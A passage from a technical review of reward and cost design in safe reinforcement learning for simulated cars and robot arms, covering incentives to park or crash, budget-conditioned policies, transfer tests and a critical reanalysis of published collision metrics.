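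In DriveVLM-RL, a car trained without the reward terms for speed, lane position and heading drove worse than one trained with the full method, but it kept moving. It averaged 14.0 km/h in tests, compared with 14.5 km/h for the full method, and reached its destination on 40% of routes. Huang and colleagues nevertheless described the outcome as "defensive stagnation", in which the car could collect reward by remaining almost stationary. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a reward based only on images won't always make a car stand still.

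### When crashing is the better choice

Designers often give the agent a small penalty at every step to encourage it to finish sooner. This discourages standing still, but it can also make the agent more likely to crash.

Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step and 5 points for a crash, which ends the episode. With 100 steps left, driving carefully to the end loses 10 points, so the agent does better by crashing immediately. This is still true with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the loss from the remaining steps to about 6.3 points. Hao's robot arm, which learned to crash, had a similar incentive.

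An arrival bonus can outweigh the step penalties. If the car earned 20 points for arriving at the end of those 100 steps, careful driving would gain 10 points overall without discounting. But the bonus helps only once the agent has learned to arrive, and early in training it may have crashed but never arrived.

The designer can fix the incentive directly by making the crash penalty larger than all the step charges the agent could avoid. For a charge of c per step and a discount factor γ, those charges can never total more than

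c / (1 − γ)

which is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 points here. A crash penalty above 10 therefore removes the benefit of ending the episode early, however many steps remain. Alternatively, the designer can add the charges for the unused steps to the crash penalty, which brings the cost of the crash in the example to 15 points.

A rule against standing still needs the same check. If rewards are usually negative, ending the episode after 90 seconds without movement lets a parked car avoid all later penalties, so the rule can encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

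### Scoring a parked car before training

A designer can find many of these problems without training an agent by computing the reward for two simple policies, one that keeps the brake on and one that drives the route competently. CARLA's built-in autopilot could serve as the second.

If a parked car scores higher than a competent driver, the problem is in the reward or the cost, and a better learning algorithm will only learn to park sooner. The designer can then recalculate both scores without the detector's false alarms to see whether they caused the problem. If the competent driver scores higher but the trained agent still parks, the problem is more likely in learning. For example, the penalty may have discouraged the agent before it learned to drive. Scoring a car that crashes immediately is also useful.

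This comparison should include any safety filter. If the filter stops the competent driver as well, changing the reward won't get the car moving.

### Paying for speed or progress

Rewarding speed is the most direct way to keep the agent moving. In the 2024 experiments, a speed reward raised the speed of LORD's car from 0.08 to 18.1 km/h, but 92% of training episodes then contained a collision. In tests the car reached its destination on 67% of routes. A plain speed reward is the same for driving fast on an empty road as for driving fast towards a stopped lorry, so the safety term must be large enough to outweigh it.

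Rewarding movement of any kind creates a different problem. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small simulated car to manoeuvre out of tight spaces. It gained 500 points for escaping and lost 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. To discourage freezing, they also rewarded it at every step for its forward or backward speed and for how fast it turned, with a further reward for moving towards the exit.

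A car driving back and forth at full speed with its wheels fully turned could earn about 4.6 points a step under their formulas. Over a 500-step episode, it would earn roughly 2,290 points, more than four times the reward for escaping. Their discount factor of 0.99 reduces this total to about 455, close to the discounted total for a car that escapes after 68 steps and earns the same movement bonus along the way.

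The trained car escaped in 72% of attempts, so it usually did more than shuttle back and forth. The best conventional planner that Xiong and colleagues tested escaped in 37%. But the trained car also averaged about five collisions per episode. They did not test the car without the movement bonus, so it's unclear how much the bonus helped.

A reward for distance along the route avoids encouraging pointless movement, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will get far. ASAP-RL, one of the hand-written rewards in the 2024 CARLA comparison, rewarded forward progress, overtaking and arrival, yet its car covered only 4 metres per episode. At its average speed of 2.9 km/h, that takes about 5 seconds, so these episodes may have ended early too.

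### A target speed that falls with risk

VLM-RL rewards the car for matching a speed that depends on how safe the scene looks:

speed reward = 1 − |v − x · v_max| / v_max

Here v is the car's speed, v_max is the maximum speed, and x is the rescaled CLIP score, from 0 for a dangerous scene to 1 for a safe one. Suppose v_max is 30 km/h. On a clear road with x = 0.8, the target speed is 24 km/h. A car at that speed gets a reward of 1, and a parked car gets 0.2. If a lorry stops ahead and x falls to 0.1, the target speed drops to 3 km/h. The parked car now gets 0.9, while a car still doing 24 km/h gets 0.3.

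The agent therefore benefits from standing still only when the scene looks dangerous. VLM-RL then multiplies the speed reward by factors for lane position, heading and stability, so a car can't make up for leaving its lane by driving at the right speed.

VLM-RL had a collision rate of 0.68 in training, compared with 0.92 for LORD with a speed reward, even though VLM-RL's car drove more than twice as far per episode. In tests, it reached its destination on 93% of routes. But VLM-RL also had a positive sentence and the extra driving terms, so the comparison doesn't show how much the changing target helped. Training VLM-RL with a fixed target speed would show this more directly.

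The main side effect is that a badly scaled score can keep the car too slow on ordinary roads. With a score of x, a parked car earns 1 − x and a car at full speed earns x. If ordinary roads score below 0.5, parking earns more than driving at full speed, and if they score close to 0, parking is almost the best the car can do. A designer should therefore check the target speeds on recordings of ordinary driving before training. The formula also slows the car whether an alarm is real or false.

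### Requiring progress and tightening the budget gradually

A *minimum-progress constraint* treats standing still as a failure and limits how often it can happen. For example, the designer could give each unfinished trip a cost of 1 and allow an average cost of 0.1 per trip, so that the car has to finish at least 90% of its trips. A second Lagrange multiplier would then raise the reward for finishing whenever the car finished too few.

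This would expose the conflict in the three-speed example. With the false alarms and a 1% collision budget, the car can finish at most a third of its trips, so no policy meets both limits. Both multipliers would keep rising, and the designer could see from this that the detector needs fixing or a limit needs loosening. With a 5% collision budget, driving slowly on every trip meets both limits.

The constraint still applies only to the average. A car could finish every easy trip and refuse every trip through the town centre, provided the refusals stayed below 10%. A separate limit for each kind of route would prevent this. The designer also has to measure progress along the route, or the car could meet a distance requirement by circling the block.

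Tightening the crash budget gradually can help keep the agent from standing still. An untrained car that crashes on half its trips can meet a 5% budget only by stopping. If the budget starts at 50% and falls as the car improves, the car can learn to drive before the limit becomes strict. The ADRC method that Zhang and colleagues tested also tightens its target gradually, though they used this to reduce overshooting rather than to prevent freezing.

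A gradual schedule can't change which policy is best under the final budget. If false alarms make parking the best choice on two-thirds of trips, the car will eventually park on those trips. The schedule also allows more collisions early on, which is acceptable in simulation but not on a public road.

### Learning to move from human drivers

Human driving data offers another way to keep a car moving, because people rarely stop without a reason. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, found that copying 30 million examples was not enough to handle complex situations. The team added artificial examples of collisions and of the car leaving the road, along with loss terms that penalised these events and encouraged progress, and the resulting model drove a real car.

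Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of Waymo's driving in San Francisco. Their reward contained only penalties, for coming within a metre of another vehicle or too close to the edge of the road. A parked car with enough space around it would score 0, the maximum. They trained the policy to maximise

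expected return + λ · average log π(human action)

where π(human action) is the probability that the policy assigns to what the human driver did, and λ is here the weight on imitation. If the human drove on through a green light, a policy that almost always brakes there gives that action a low probability and scores badly on the second term. The human data therefore supplies the reason to move that the penalties lack.

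These are the results for policies that Lu and colleagues trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure is a 10-second scene in which the car collided or left the road:

| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation only | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Imitation and penalties | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

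The car trained only with penalties did not freeze completely, perhaps because the scenes were so short. But it covered about 29% less distance than the human driver and failed more often than the other methods across all scenes. Adding imitation made up more than half of the missing distance and reduced failures. The combined method was clearly better than imitation alone only in the hardest scenes, and across all scenes it failed slightly more often.

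Lu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for progress. A small reward considerably increased the distance the car covered with little effect on safety, while a large one made the policy worse. When they trained the combined method on all scenes instead of the most difficult 10%, the car covered 95% of the distance human drivers did, but with more failures and much more variation between runs. Training mainly on dangerous situations may therefore make a car more cautious everywhere.

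In one scene, the penalty-only car slowed down in an intersection and the vehicle behind ran into it. The simulation exaggerated the danger of slowing down because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so the one behind could not brake. This also affected the combined method. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined, another vehicle hit the car after it had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation alone. In replayed traffic, an agent can learn not to freeze merely because other vehicles can't react, and it has no chance to learn that other drivers may make room for it.

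## Testing rules and policies in unseen situations

A driving policy that works in its training town can fail elsewhere because the streets differ, the traffic is heavier or the road is wet. If a test changes all of these at once, the designer can't tell which change caused a failure.

What has to carry over depends on whether the designer trains again. To train a new policy in the new setting, they need only the *signal* to carry over, meaning the calculation that produces the reward or cost. To deploy the existing policy, they need the policy itself to cope. Five kinds of change test different things:

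| Change | Example | What the signal must do | What the deployed policy must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout or traffic | A new town with twice as many cars | Score crashes correctly on unfamiliar streets | Steer and brake correctly there |
| Kind of hazard | The first electric scooters | React to something its descriptions may leave out | Detect the scooter and avoid it |
| Wording | "Keep off the lava" instead of "do not touch lava" | Give the same costs as before | Act as before, if it receives the text |
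| Rule or budget | Water forbidden instead of lava, or a 1% limit instead of 5% | Give different costs, if the rule changed | Accept the new rule or limit as an input |
| Sensors or physics | A real camera, or a wet road | Score the new images like the old ones | Recognise the scene and allow for longer braking |

A model used only in training can't help a deployed policy recognise a new hazard. In DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues remove the object detector and both vision-language models before the car drives. Qwen3-VL could probably describe a tree that has fallen across the road, but it is no longer running. The policy relies on its map-like view from above, so it can't detect a fallen tree that the map doesn't show. Even if the map shows the tree, the policy may not brake, because it never encountered one in training.

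VLTSafe, the robot-arm system, still uses GPT-4o at deployment, so GPT-4o can mark an unfamiliar object as fragile. Unlike DriveVLM-RL's car, the arm therefore depends on GPT-4o being right.

### New towns and heavier traffic

In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained VLM-RL in CARLA's Town 2 with 20 other vehicles and tested it in four towns it had never driven in. They compared it with ChatScene-SAC, which uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving, and Revolve, in which a language model writes the reward code with human feedback. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

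| Test | VLM-RL | ChatScene-SAC | Revolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2, as in training | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Town 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Town 3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Town 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Town 5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Town 2, no other vehicles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Town 2, 40 other vehicles | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

VLM-RL had the best or joint best success rate in every test, which is good evidence that its policy had not simply memorised Town 2. The results are weaker evidence that a language reward helps a policy generalise, because VLM-RL already had a higher success rate than ChatScene-SAC in Town 2, and its lead shrank slightly in the new towns. VLM-RL's average fell from 0.93 in Town 2 to 0.86 in the new towns, while ChatScene-SAC's fell from 0.73 to 0.72.

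The new towns may also have been easier because the car met less traffic there. VLM-RL's car averaged 19.3 km/h in Town 2 with traffic and 23.8 km/h without it. In the four new towns it averaged between 21.7 and 22.9 km/h, closer to its speed without traffic. If Huang and colleagues put the same 20 vehicles into larger towns, the car would have met fewer of them. Lighter traffic could explain why it did better in Town 1 than in the town where it trained.

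VLM-RL's success rate in Town 4, which has the longest routes, varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If each of the three trained policies drove ten routes there, the only results that fit the reported average and standard deviation are 9, 9 and 3 successes. The same three policies did about equally well in Town 2.

Doubling the traffic in Town 2 cut VLM-RL's success rate to 0.80, and LORD's successes in Highway-env also fell as traffic grew denser. In dense traffic, VLM-RL succeeded on only one more drive in thirty than ChatScene-SAC, but its collisions were much gentler, with an average impact speed of 0.11 km/h compared with 2.71 km/h. The VLM-RL car also slowed to 16.1 km/h, a sensible response to the traffic that the policy made without retraining.

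### The same towns with pedestrians

The results were far worse in 2026, when Huang and colleagues repeated the test for DriveVLM-RL with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They retrained VLM-RL and a version of ChatScene for comparison. Success rates in the four new towns averaged 14.3% for ChatScene, 6.8% for VLM-RL and 5.8% for DriveVLM-RL.

Collisions don't explain most of these failures. The published averages imply the following counts, if each of the three policies per method drove ten routes in every town and a collision ended the drive:

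| Method and place | Arrived | Collided | Ended another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL, training town | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| DriveVLM-RL, new towns | 7 | 34 | 79 |
| VLM-RL, training town | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| VLM-RL, new towns | 8 | 27 | 85 |
| ChatScene, training town | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| ChatScene, new towns | 17 | 40 | 63 |

Drives ended early only because of a collision, a long standstill or a lane departure. The cars averaged 13 to 20 km/h, so most of the early endings not explained by collisions were probably lane departures. Lane departures are failures of ordinary driving on unfamiliar roads, which a better description of pedestrians would not fix.

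In a new town, VLM-RL scored 0.86 in 2024 and 0.07 in 2026. As in the training town, the added road users can't explain the whole drop, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much harder pedestrians make driving in a new town.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that DriveVLM-RL had the lowest impact speed in every new town, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for each of the other methods. Slower impacts could be much less harmful to pedestrians. But DriveVLM-RL collided more often than VLM-RL in three of the four towns, and some of the speeds come from very few crashes. For example, VLM-RL's 6.8 km/h in Town 5 is consistent with a single collision at about 20 km/h, averaged with zeros for two runs that had none.

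The traffic density test gave a more favourable result. With 40 vehicles in the training town, DriveVLM-RL arrived on 33% of drives and collided on 30%, compared with 27% and 50% for VLM-RL and 20% and 80% for ChatScene. DriveVLM-RL's collision rate is too far below ChatScene's to put down to luck in the traffic, but it arrived on only two more drives out of thirty than VLM-RL.

### Old rules in new words and new places

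HAZARD-WORLD was designed to test new wordings. Yang and colleagues used 5,000 new maps to test the grid rules they had held back. They also changed the reward for the key from 3 to −3, so an agent that had learned to collect keys now had to leave them alone. The environment gave the agent no costs during this phase, so its interpreter had to infer them from the unfamiliar text while the policy learned the new task.

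The agent had seen all the rules in training, but in different words. The test therefore covers new wording, but the maps and rewards changed too. If an agent steps on lava, the interpreter may have misinterpreted the sentence, or the policy may not yet have adjusted to the new rewards. Running the old wordings on the new maps would distinguish between these causes.

Lou and colleagues did not hold back any rules for testing. But their results without GPT-3.5's shortening step show that wording can affect the signal even when the rule stays the same.

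TTCT's reported accuracy of 98% is also weak evidence that it can handle new wordings. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong and colleagues randomly put 80% of their trajectory-rule pairs into the training set and 20% into the test set, so the same sentence could appear in both, paired with different trajectories.

Dong and colleagues tested transfer in LavaWall, a grid where a wall of lava with one gap separates the agent from its reward. They had trained TTCT only on the HAZARD-WORLD grid and used it without further training to supply costs for a policy in LavaWall. That policy broke its rules about as rarely as one trained on the true costs.

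The result supports reusing the signal, so the designer wouldn't have to write a new cost function for each map. It doesn't show that a trained policy transfers, because the policy learned in LavaWall itself. It also doesn't show that TTCT can handle a new hazard, because lava was already one of the three hazards in TTCT's training grid. LavaWall mainly changed how the lava was arranged, although Dong and colleagues describe it as having different hazardous materials.

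TTCT's health-point rules combine several hazards, and some also restore a point for touching water. TTCT was trained on rules of this type, so its success with them doesn't show whether it can handle new combinations. A designer could test this by training it on rules that only deduct points and rules that only restore them, then testing it on rules that do both.

### Changing the budget without retraining

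PPO-Lagrangian learns a policy for one cost budget. If a city lowers its limit from 5% to 1%, the designer has to train the policy again. A *budget-conditioned policy* takes the budget as an input along with its observation, so the operator can change the limit without retraining.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of a car that needs different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city. Their method first collects experience under a few budgets, then learns to predict future reward and cost for budgets in between. The prediction has the form

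Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

where Q is the predicted total after action a in state s under budget d. The vector ψ depends on the situation and the action, and z depends only on the budget. The method can therefore estimate Q for an unseen budget by changing z alone.

It then works out how often the policy should choose each action under each budget:

q(a | s, d) ∝ π(a | s, d) · exp((Q_reward − λ · Q_cost) / η)

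The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and η controls how strongly the method favours the better actions. Each budget has its own Lagrange multiplier λ, so a stricter budget makes costly actions less likely. The policy then learns to imitate these choices for many budgets, including some absent from the collected experience.

Yao and colleagues proved a limit on the prediction error that becomes small with enough training budgets. The proof assumes that z is close to a polynomial in the budget, and it covers only budgets between the lowest and highest used in training. The three-speed car shows why the range matters. At a 1% budget it earns 6 points a trip by driving slowly, and at 10% it earns 10 by driving fast. A straight line between these points correctly predicts 7.8 at a 5% budget. At 0.5% the same line predicts 5.8, but the car can earn at most 3 because it has to park on half its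 trips, and nothing it learned between 1% and 10% involved parking.

More recent methods learn from recorded data instead of by trial and error. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RCDT, which trains one policy for several budgets and adds a cost penalty with an automatically adjusted weight. An older method, CDT, takes the desired reward and cost as inputs. In comparisons on complex tasks, *GAS* (2026) found that CDT did not follow its budget closely, exceeding tight budgets and acting too cautiously with loose ones.

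The tests in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) include four navigation tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. CDT exceeded the limit on three tasks. CCAC, another adaptive method, exceeded it on all four, with an average cost of up to 4.8. The paper's own method and a rival, CAPS, stayed within the limit on all four. But on the two button-pressing tasks, their rewards were between 0.04 and 0.16, compared with 0.46 to 0.68 for the methods that exceeded the limit. Some of the cautious policies may have stayed within the limit largely by not pursuing the task.

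Meeting several limits at once is harder. *CORMA* (2026) aims to handle unseen combinations of budgets. It scores each policy by its worst cost relative to the limit, so good results elsewhere can't offset a violation. By this measure, two older methods, BCQ-Lag and BC-Safe, each met every limit on only one of ten tasks.

A budget that works in one task may also be meaningless in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to six tasks. Agents earned high returns when running or reaching a goal, but almost none when pushing a box or pressing buttons. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any positive budget depends on the environment, and that critical safety rules should use a budget of zero. A zero budget means the same thing in every task, but it also keeps the three-speed car parked.

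Changing the budget doesn't change which steps count as unsafe, so the designer needs another method when the rule itself changes. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) separate what the agent expects to encounter from how much each encounter counts toward the budget. For example, an agent's current policy might lead it onto lava twice and water three times. If the rule switches from avoiding lava to avoiding water, the predicted total changes from 2 to 3, and the agent doesn't have to relearn how its actions lead it to either. The policy still needs some retraining to avoid the water, so the agent adapts faster but not immediately.

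### New combinations on a real robot arm

Saxena and colleagues tested whether VLTSafe's policy could follow combinations of object rules that it had not practised. They trained one policy with a fixed rule for each object and another with rules that changed at random. The first completed 79.5% of attempts safely with its usual rules, but its success fell by 12.5% when the rules varied. The second succeeded in 78.5% of attempts, though its advantage shrank quickly as the number of objects grew.

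Every combination used the same four kinds of contact rule. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can apply familiar rules to different objects, but not whether it can follow a new kind of rule.

The network represents each object as a separate vector, so it can accept eight objects after training with six. It also directs each object's attention mainly to its three nearest neighbours, since a mug at the far end of the table rarely affects the next movement. Without this restriction, going from six objects to twelve cut safe successes by 60.5%, about twice as much as with it.

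Saxena and colleagues then ran the policy on a real Franka Panda arm without further training. In the run they describe in most detail, the table held eight objects. The arm brushed against a plush toy, which its rules allowed, then lifted the box over a bowl and put it down away from a porcelain mug. The policy had to handle more objects, a new combination of rules, real physics and imperfect tracking at once.

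The few successful runs suggest that a policy trained in simulation can follow such rules on hardware, but they don't show how often it would fail. The researchers also arranged the real table to match the simulation closely, and their software tracked each object's position, so the policy never had to interpret a camera image.

Huang and colleagues tested only DriveVLM-RL's reward signal on real-world data; the trained policy did not drive the vehicle. They used a recording from a full-size vehicle passing a stationary obstacle and calculated the reward afterwards. The reward fell as the vehicle approached the obstacle and recovered once it had passed. It is unclear why the obstacle triggered the larger model, because the detector is supposed to respond only to people, two-wheelers and animals.

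To drive a real car, the policy would need a substitute for its map, which CARLA generates from exact data on every object. The style of the map can also matter. When Huang and colleagues retrained VLM-RL with the simulator's built-in view from above instead of their own, its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.78. Without retraining, a policy given a different map could do much worse. Jiang and colleagues used a learned policy to control a production car, but on a surface with similar grip to the simulated one.

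### Do prohibitions carry over better than goals?

Yang and colleagues argue that rules about what to avoid should transfer well because they are separate from the task. An agent that understands "don't touch lava" can apply the rule whether its task is to collect keys or avoid them. The same seems true of driving, where the destination changes but hitting a cyclist is bad on every trip.

The HAZARD-WORLD and LavaWall results fit this argument, but both reused hazards from training. A new hazard may be one that the sentence doesn't describe. A sentence about two colliding cars leaves out cyclists and the edge of the road in every town, and in the earlier tests VLM-RL's language score did little to protect cyclists or keep the car on the road.

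DriveVLM-RL can write a new sentence during training, but only after its detector finds an object from one of eleven listed categories. Huang and colleagues chose a larger detector partly because the smallest one they tried, in one example, missed a distant pedestrian and mistook a fire hydrant for a person. Even with the larger detector, the system would still have to rely on its fixed sentences for hazards outside those categories.

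A rule can also allow limited contact with a familiar hazard. One HAZARD-WORLD rule lets the agent cross lava up to five times because it has special shoes. An agent that had learned to avoid all lava would be safe, but might not reach its reward.

Goals can transfer just as easily when the policy receives them as inputs. VLM-RL's car received 15 route points in every town, so it didn't need retraining for a new destination. Its sentence about collisions was used only during training, so changing that sentence would have required a new policy. Whether the agent receives an instruction while it acts may therefore matter more than whether the instruction is positive or negative. No experiment here compares goals and prohibitions fairly, because none gives both to the policy in the same form.

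### A test plan

Before testing anything new, the designer should run several independently trained policies in the original setting and decide how large a drop they will accept. Ten percentage points is a reasonable starting value for a research simulator, though far too generous for a public road. They can then make one change at a time:

| Change | Keep the same | Count as failure |
|---|---|---|
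| New street layout | Vehicles per kilometre of road, weather, kinds of road user | Arrivals fall by more than 10 points in any town, or any one policy collapses |
| Twice the traffic | Town and routes | Collisions rise by more than 10 points, or the car avoids them by no longer arriving |
| One new kind of hazard | Position, size and movement of a familiar hazard that it replaces | The car hits the new hazard clearly more often than the familiar one |
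| New wording | Meaning, map and starting position | Violations rise for any wording, even if the average stays low |
| New rule or combination | Map and task | The agent breaks the new rule, or acts the same when the rule is removed |
| New budget | Everything else | Average cost exceeds the limit, or behaviour barely changes between strict and loose limits |
| New sensor | Recorded routes and hazards | The signal misses hazards it used to catch, or the policy chooses clearly different actions |
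| Less grip | Layout, traffic and sensor | The car starts braking no earlier and hits obstacles it used to avoid |

The designer should test the signal on recordings before running the policy with a new hazard, wording or sensor. Retraining the policy on a signal that fails this test won't help. If the signal works but the deployed policy fails, retraining with the new examples might help.

Tests should cover budgets both inside and outside the training range. For example, a policy trained with budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% could be tested at 3% and then at 0.5%. If it can't meet the 0.5% limit, it should stop or hand over control rather than continue as though the limit were 1%.

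Once the policy has passed a test of each change alone, the designer can combine changes, starting with pairs that are likely to interact, such as heavy traffic and a wet road. A car that handles each condition separately may still fail when they occur together, because the wet road increases its stopping distance and the traffic leaves it less space to stop.

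## Measuring whether collisions fell

A car may crash on half as many trips because it has become safer or because it drove half as far. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the researchers counted, how far the car drove, and how much the result changes when they repeat the training.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | How it can improve without safer driving |
|---|---|---|
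| Collision rate | Share of episodes that contain a collision | The car drives less, or the episodes are shorter |
| Collisions per kilometre | Collisions divided by distance | The car adds easy kilometres on empty roads |
| Collisions per 1,000 time steps | Collisions divided by time | The car waits |
| Collision speed | Speed at impact | Extra gentle collisions pull the average down |
| Cost above budget | Average cost minus the budget | Many clean trips offset a disastrous one |
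| Success rate | Share of trips that reach the destination | The researchers choose easier routes |

The collision rate depends heavily on how long an episode can last. When Huang and colleagues trained VLM-RL, a car that avoided collisions could drive up to 3,000 metres per episode. Suppose a car has a constant risk of 0.38 collisions per kilometre. Its chance of crashing within L kilometres is

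1 − e^(−0.38 L)

which is 68% for 3 kilometres and 17% for 500 metres. The same driver would therefore look four times safer if the researchers cut the episodes to 500 metres. With the 3,000-metre limit, this car would average about 1,790 metres per episode. VLM-RL's real figures were a collision rate of 0.68 and 1,780 metres, so the example is close to what happened.

Collision speed can reflect both how hard a car crashes and how often. If drives without a crash count as zero, a car that crashes at 40 km/h on one drive in a hundred averages 0.4 km/h, which is a better score than that of a car that touches a bumper at 1 km/h on every drive. Huang and colleagues report in the abstract of DriveVLM-RL that its collision speed was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest baseline that used a vision-language model. DriveVLM-RL's car collided on about 6 of 30 drives in its training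 town, so the 1.75 km/h could come from very gentle impacts, or from impacts at nearly 9 km/h averaged with zeros for the other 24 drives.

Measures of task completion can also be misread. In the VLM-RL paper, "route completion" means the number of routes finished per episode during training (4.4) and the average share of a route covered during testing (0.97). A car can also reach its destination despite making contact with something on the way. In Town 1, VLM-RL succeeded on every drive but had an average collision speed of 0.03 km/h, so at least one successful drive seems to have included contact.

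### Fourteen thousand collisions per kilometre

Huang and colleagues reported several collision measures for each of 14 methods. These are five of them at the end of training:

| Reward | Collision rate | Collisions per km | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Steps between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 0.013 | 14,009 | 14.0 | 54,965 |
| Chen-SAC (hand-written) | 0.12 | 20.3 | 6.2 | 2,325 |
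| Revolve (written by a language model) | 0.76 | 20.5 | 5.5 | 1,556 |
| LORD plus a speed reward | 0.92 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1,954 |
| VLM-RL | 0.68 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 5,920 |

The car trained only with a collision penalty had the lowest collision rate of the 14 cars but the most collisions per kilometre. It hardly moved, so it had almost no opportunity to hit anything, but its few collisions were divided by a very short distance. VLM-RL's car ranked ninth on collision rate and had the fewest collisions per kilometre.

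The figure of 14,009 is still too high to be a simple ratio. At 0.013 collisions and 0.21 metres per episode, the car had about 62 collisions per kilometre. VLM-RL's averages give 0.38 per kilometre, not the reported 2.5. The paper probably calculated a rate for each episode and then averaged the rates, so a crash near the starting point can dominate the result. Suppose one episode ends in a crash after 1 metre and another covers 999 metres safely. Together they have one collision per kilometre, but their separate rates are 1,000 and 0, which average 500.

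VLM-RL beats the collision-only car under either calculation, but other rankings change. The published table gives Chen-SAC 20.3 collisions per kilometre and ChatScene-SAC 4.6. Dividing average collisions by average distance instead gives 0.8 and 1.2, which puts Chen-SAC ahead. Chen-SAC's car still didn't drive well. Its episodes were short although it rarely crashed, so most of them probably ended when it left its lane, which none of these measures include.

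The two time-based columns are also inconsistent, although one should be roughly the inverse of the other. A car that goes 54,965 steps between collisions has 0.018 collisions per 1,000 steps, not 14.0. The collision-only car ranks best of the 14 in one column and second worst in the other. If a paper gives the total number of collisions, kilometres and steps, readers can calculate any of these rates themselves.

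### Checking VLM-RL's headline

The abstract of the VLM-RL paper gives a 10.5% reduction in collision rate and a 104.6% increase in route completion over "state-of-the-art baselines". The first number matches a comparison with Revolve and the second matches a comparison with LORD plus a speed reward:

| Compared with | Collision rate | Change | Routes per episode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolve | 0.76 to 0.68 | −10.5% | 1.9 to 4.4 | +132% |
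| LORD plus a speed reward | 0.92 to 0.68 | −26% | 2.15 to 4.4 | +104.6% |

Combining two baselines in one sentence understated VLM-RL's improvement, though it usually makes a method look better. Either baseline alone would have given VLM-RL an equal or larger improvement on both measures. Huang and colleagues seem to have picked the strongest competitor on each measure, after excluding eight methods that had lower collision rates but completed less than one route per episode. That choice is sensible, but the abstract doesn't mention it.

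The 10.5% is also very uncertain. Revolve's collision rate was 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.28 over three training runs. No run can have a rate above 1, so one run must have had a rate below 0.5, which is better than VLM-RL's average. Revolve averaged 20.5 collisions per kilometre with a standard deviation of 25.1, so one run must have had about 50. This was probably the same run, with a car that hardly drove. If so, the other two Revolve runs crashed in more than 85% of episodes, and the failed run made Revolve look safer than it was.

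Accounting for distance makes the case for VLM-RL stronger than its headline result does. The published rates are 2.5 collisions per kilometre for VLM-RL and 4.6 for ChatScene-SAC, and both varied by less than 1 between runs. Dividing average collisions by average distance instead puts VLM-RL's rate at about a third of ChatScene-SAC's.

These figures all come from training, when the car was still exploring. For its tests on ten fixed routes, the paper reports collision speed and success but no collision rate, so those tests can't confirm the 10.5% figure.

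### One method in four environments

Tetteh and Fleming's September 2026 evaluation is much more thorough about uncertainty. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also received their CLIP bonus. They counted an episode as a *violation* if its cost exceeded the budget of 25 and as a *catastrophe* if it exceeded 100.

"Catastrophe" is a strong word for exceeding a threshold on total contact time. On the racing track, each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, and a full second adds 25. A car that leans on a barrier for just over four seconds therefore counts as a catastrophe, while a car that hits 25 barriers at full speed for one step each stays within the threshold.

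The three MetaDrive settings differ in both traffic and map size. The fourth environment, from Bullet Safety-Gym, is a room where a car has to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. These are the catastrophe rates:

| Environment | Training runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easiest | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
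| MetaDrive, middle | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| MetaDrive, hardest | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

CLIP's bonus coincided with fewer catastrophes in one environment, more in another and no detectable change in two. Violations followed the same pattern, falling from 39.2% to 26.0% in the hardest setting and rising from 18.0% to 38.7% in the easiest. The results improve steadily from the easiest setting to the hardest, as traffic gets heavier and the map grows from three blocks to seven. The bonus might help in heavy traffic, but the experiment can't separate the effect of traffic from that of map size.

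Tetteh and Fleming calculated the intervals by resampling whole training runs rather than individual drives. In the hardest setting, each method's 500 drives came from only ten policies, and those policies differed a lot. The baseline's catastrophe rate ranged from 14% for its best run to 60% for its worst. Treating all 500 drives as independent would give an interval of about −17.6 to −6.8, little more than half as wide as the published one, and would greatly overstate how much the experiment established.

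Nine of the ten runs in the hardest setting had a lower catastrophe rate with CLIP than the baseline run with the same random seed. In one pair the rate fell from 60% to 18%, and without that pair the average improvement shrinks from 12.2 points to 8.9. In the easiest setting, the rate was higher with CLIP in all three pairs, but resampling three runs gives only a rough confidence interval, and an exact test with three runs per method can't produce a p-value below 0.05. The increase is still a serious warning sign, and nobody has found its cause.

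### Training the same thing twice

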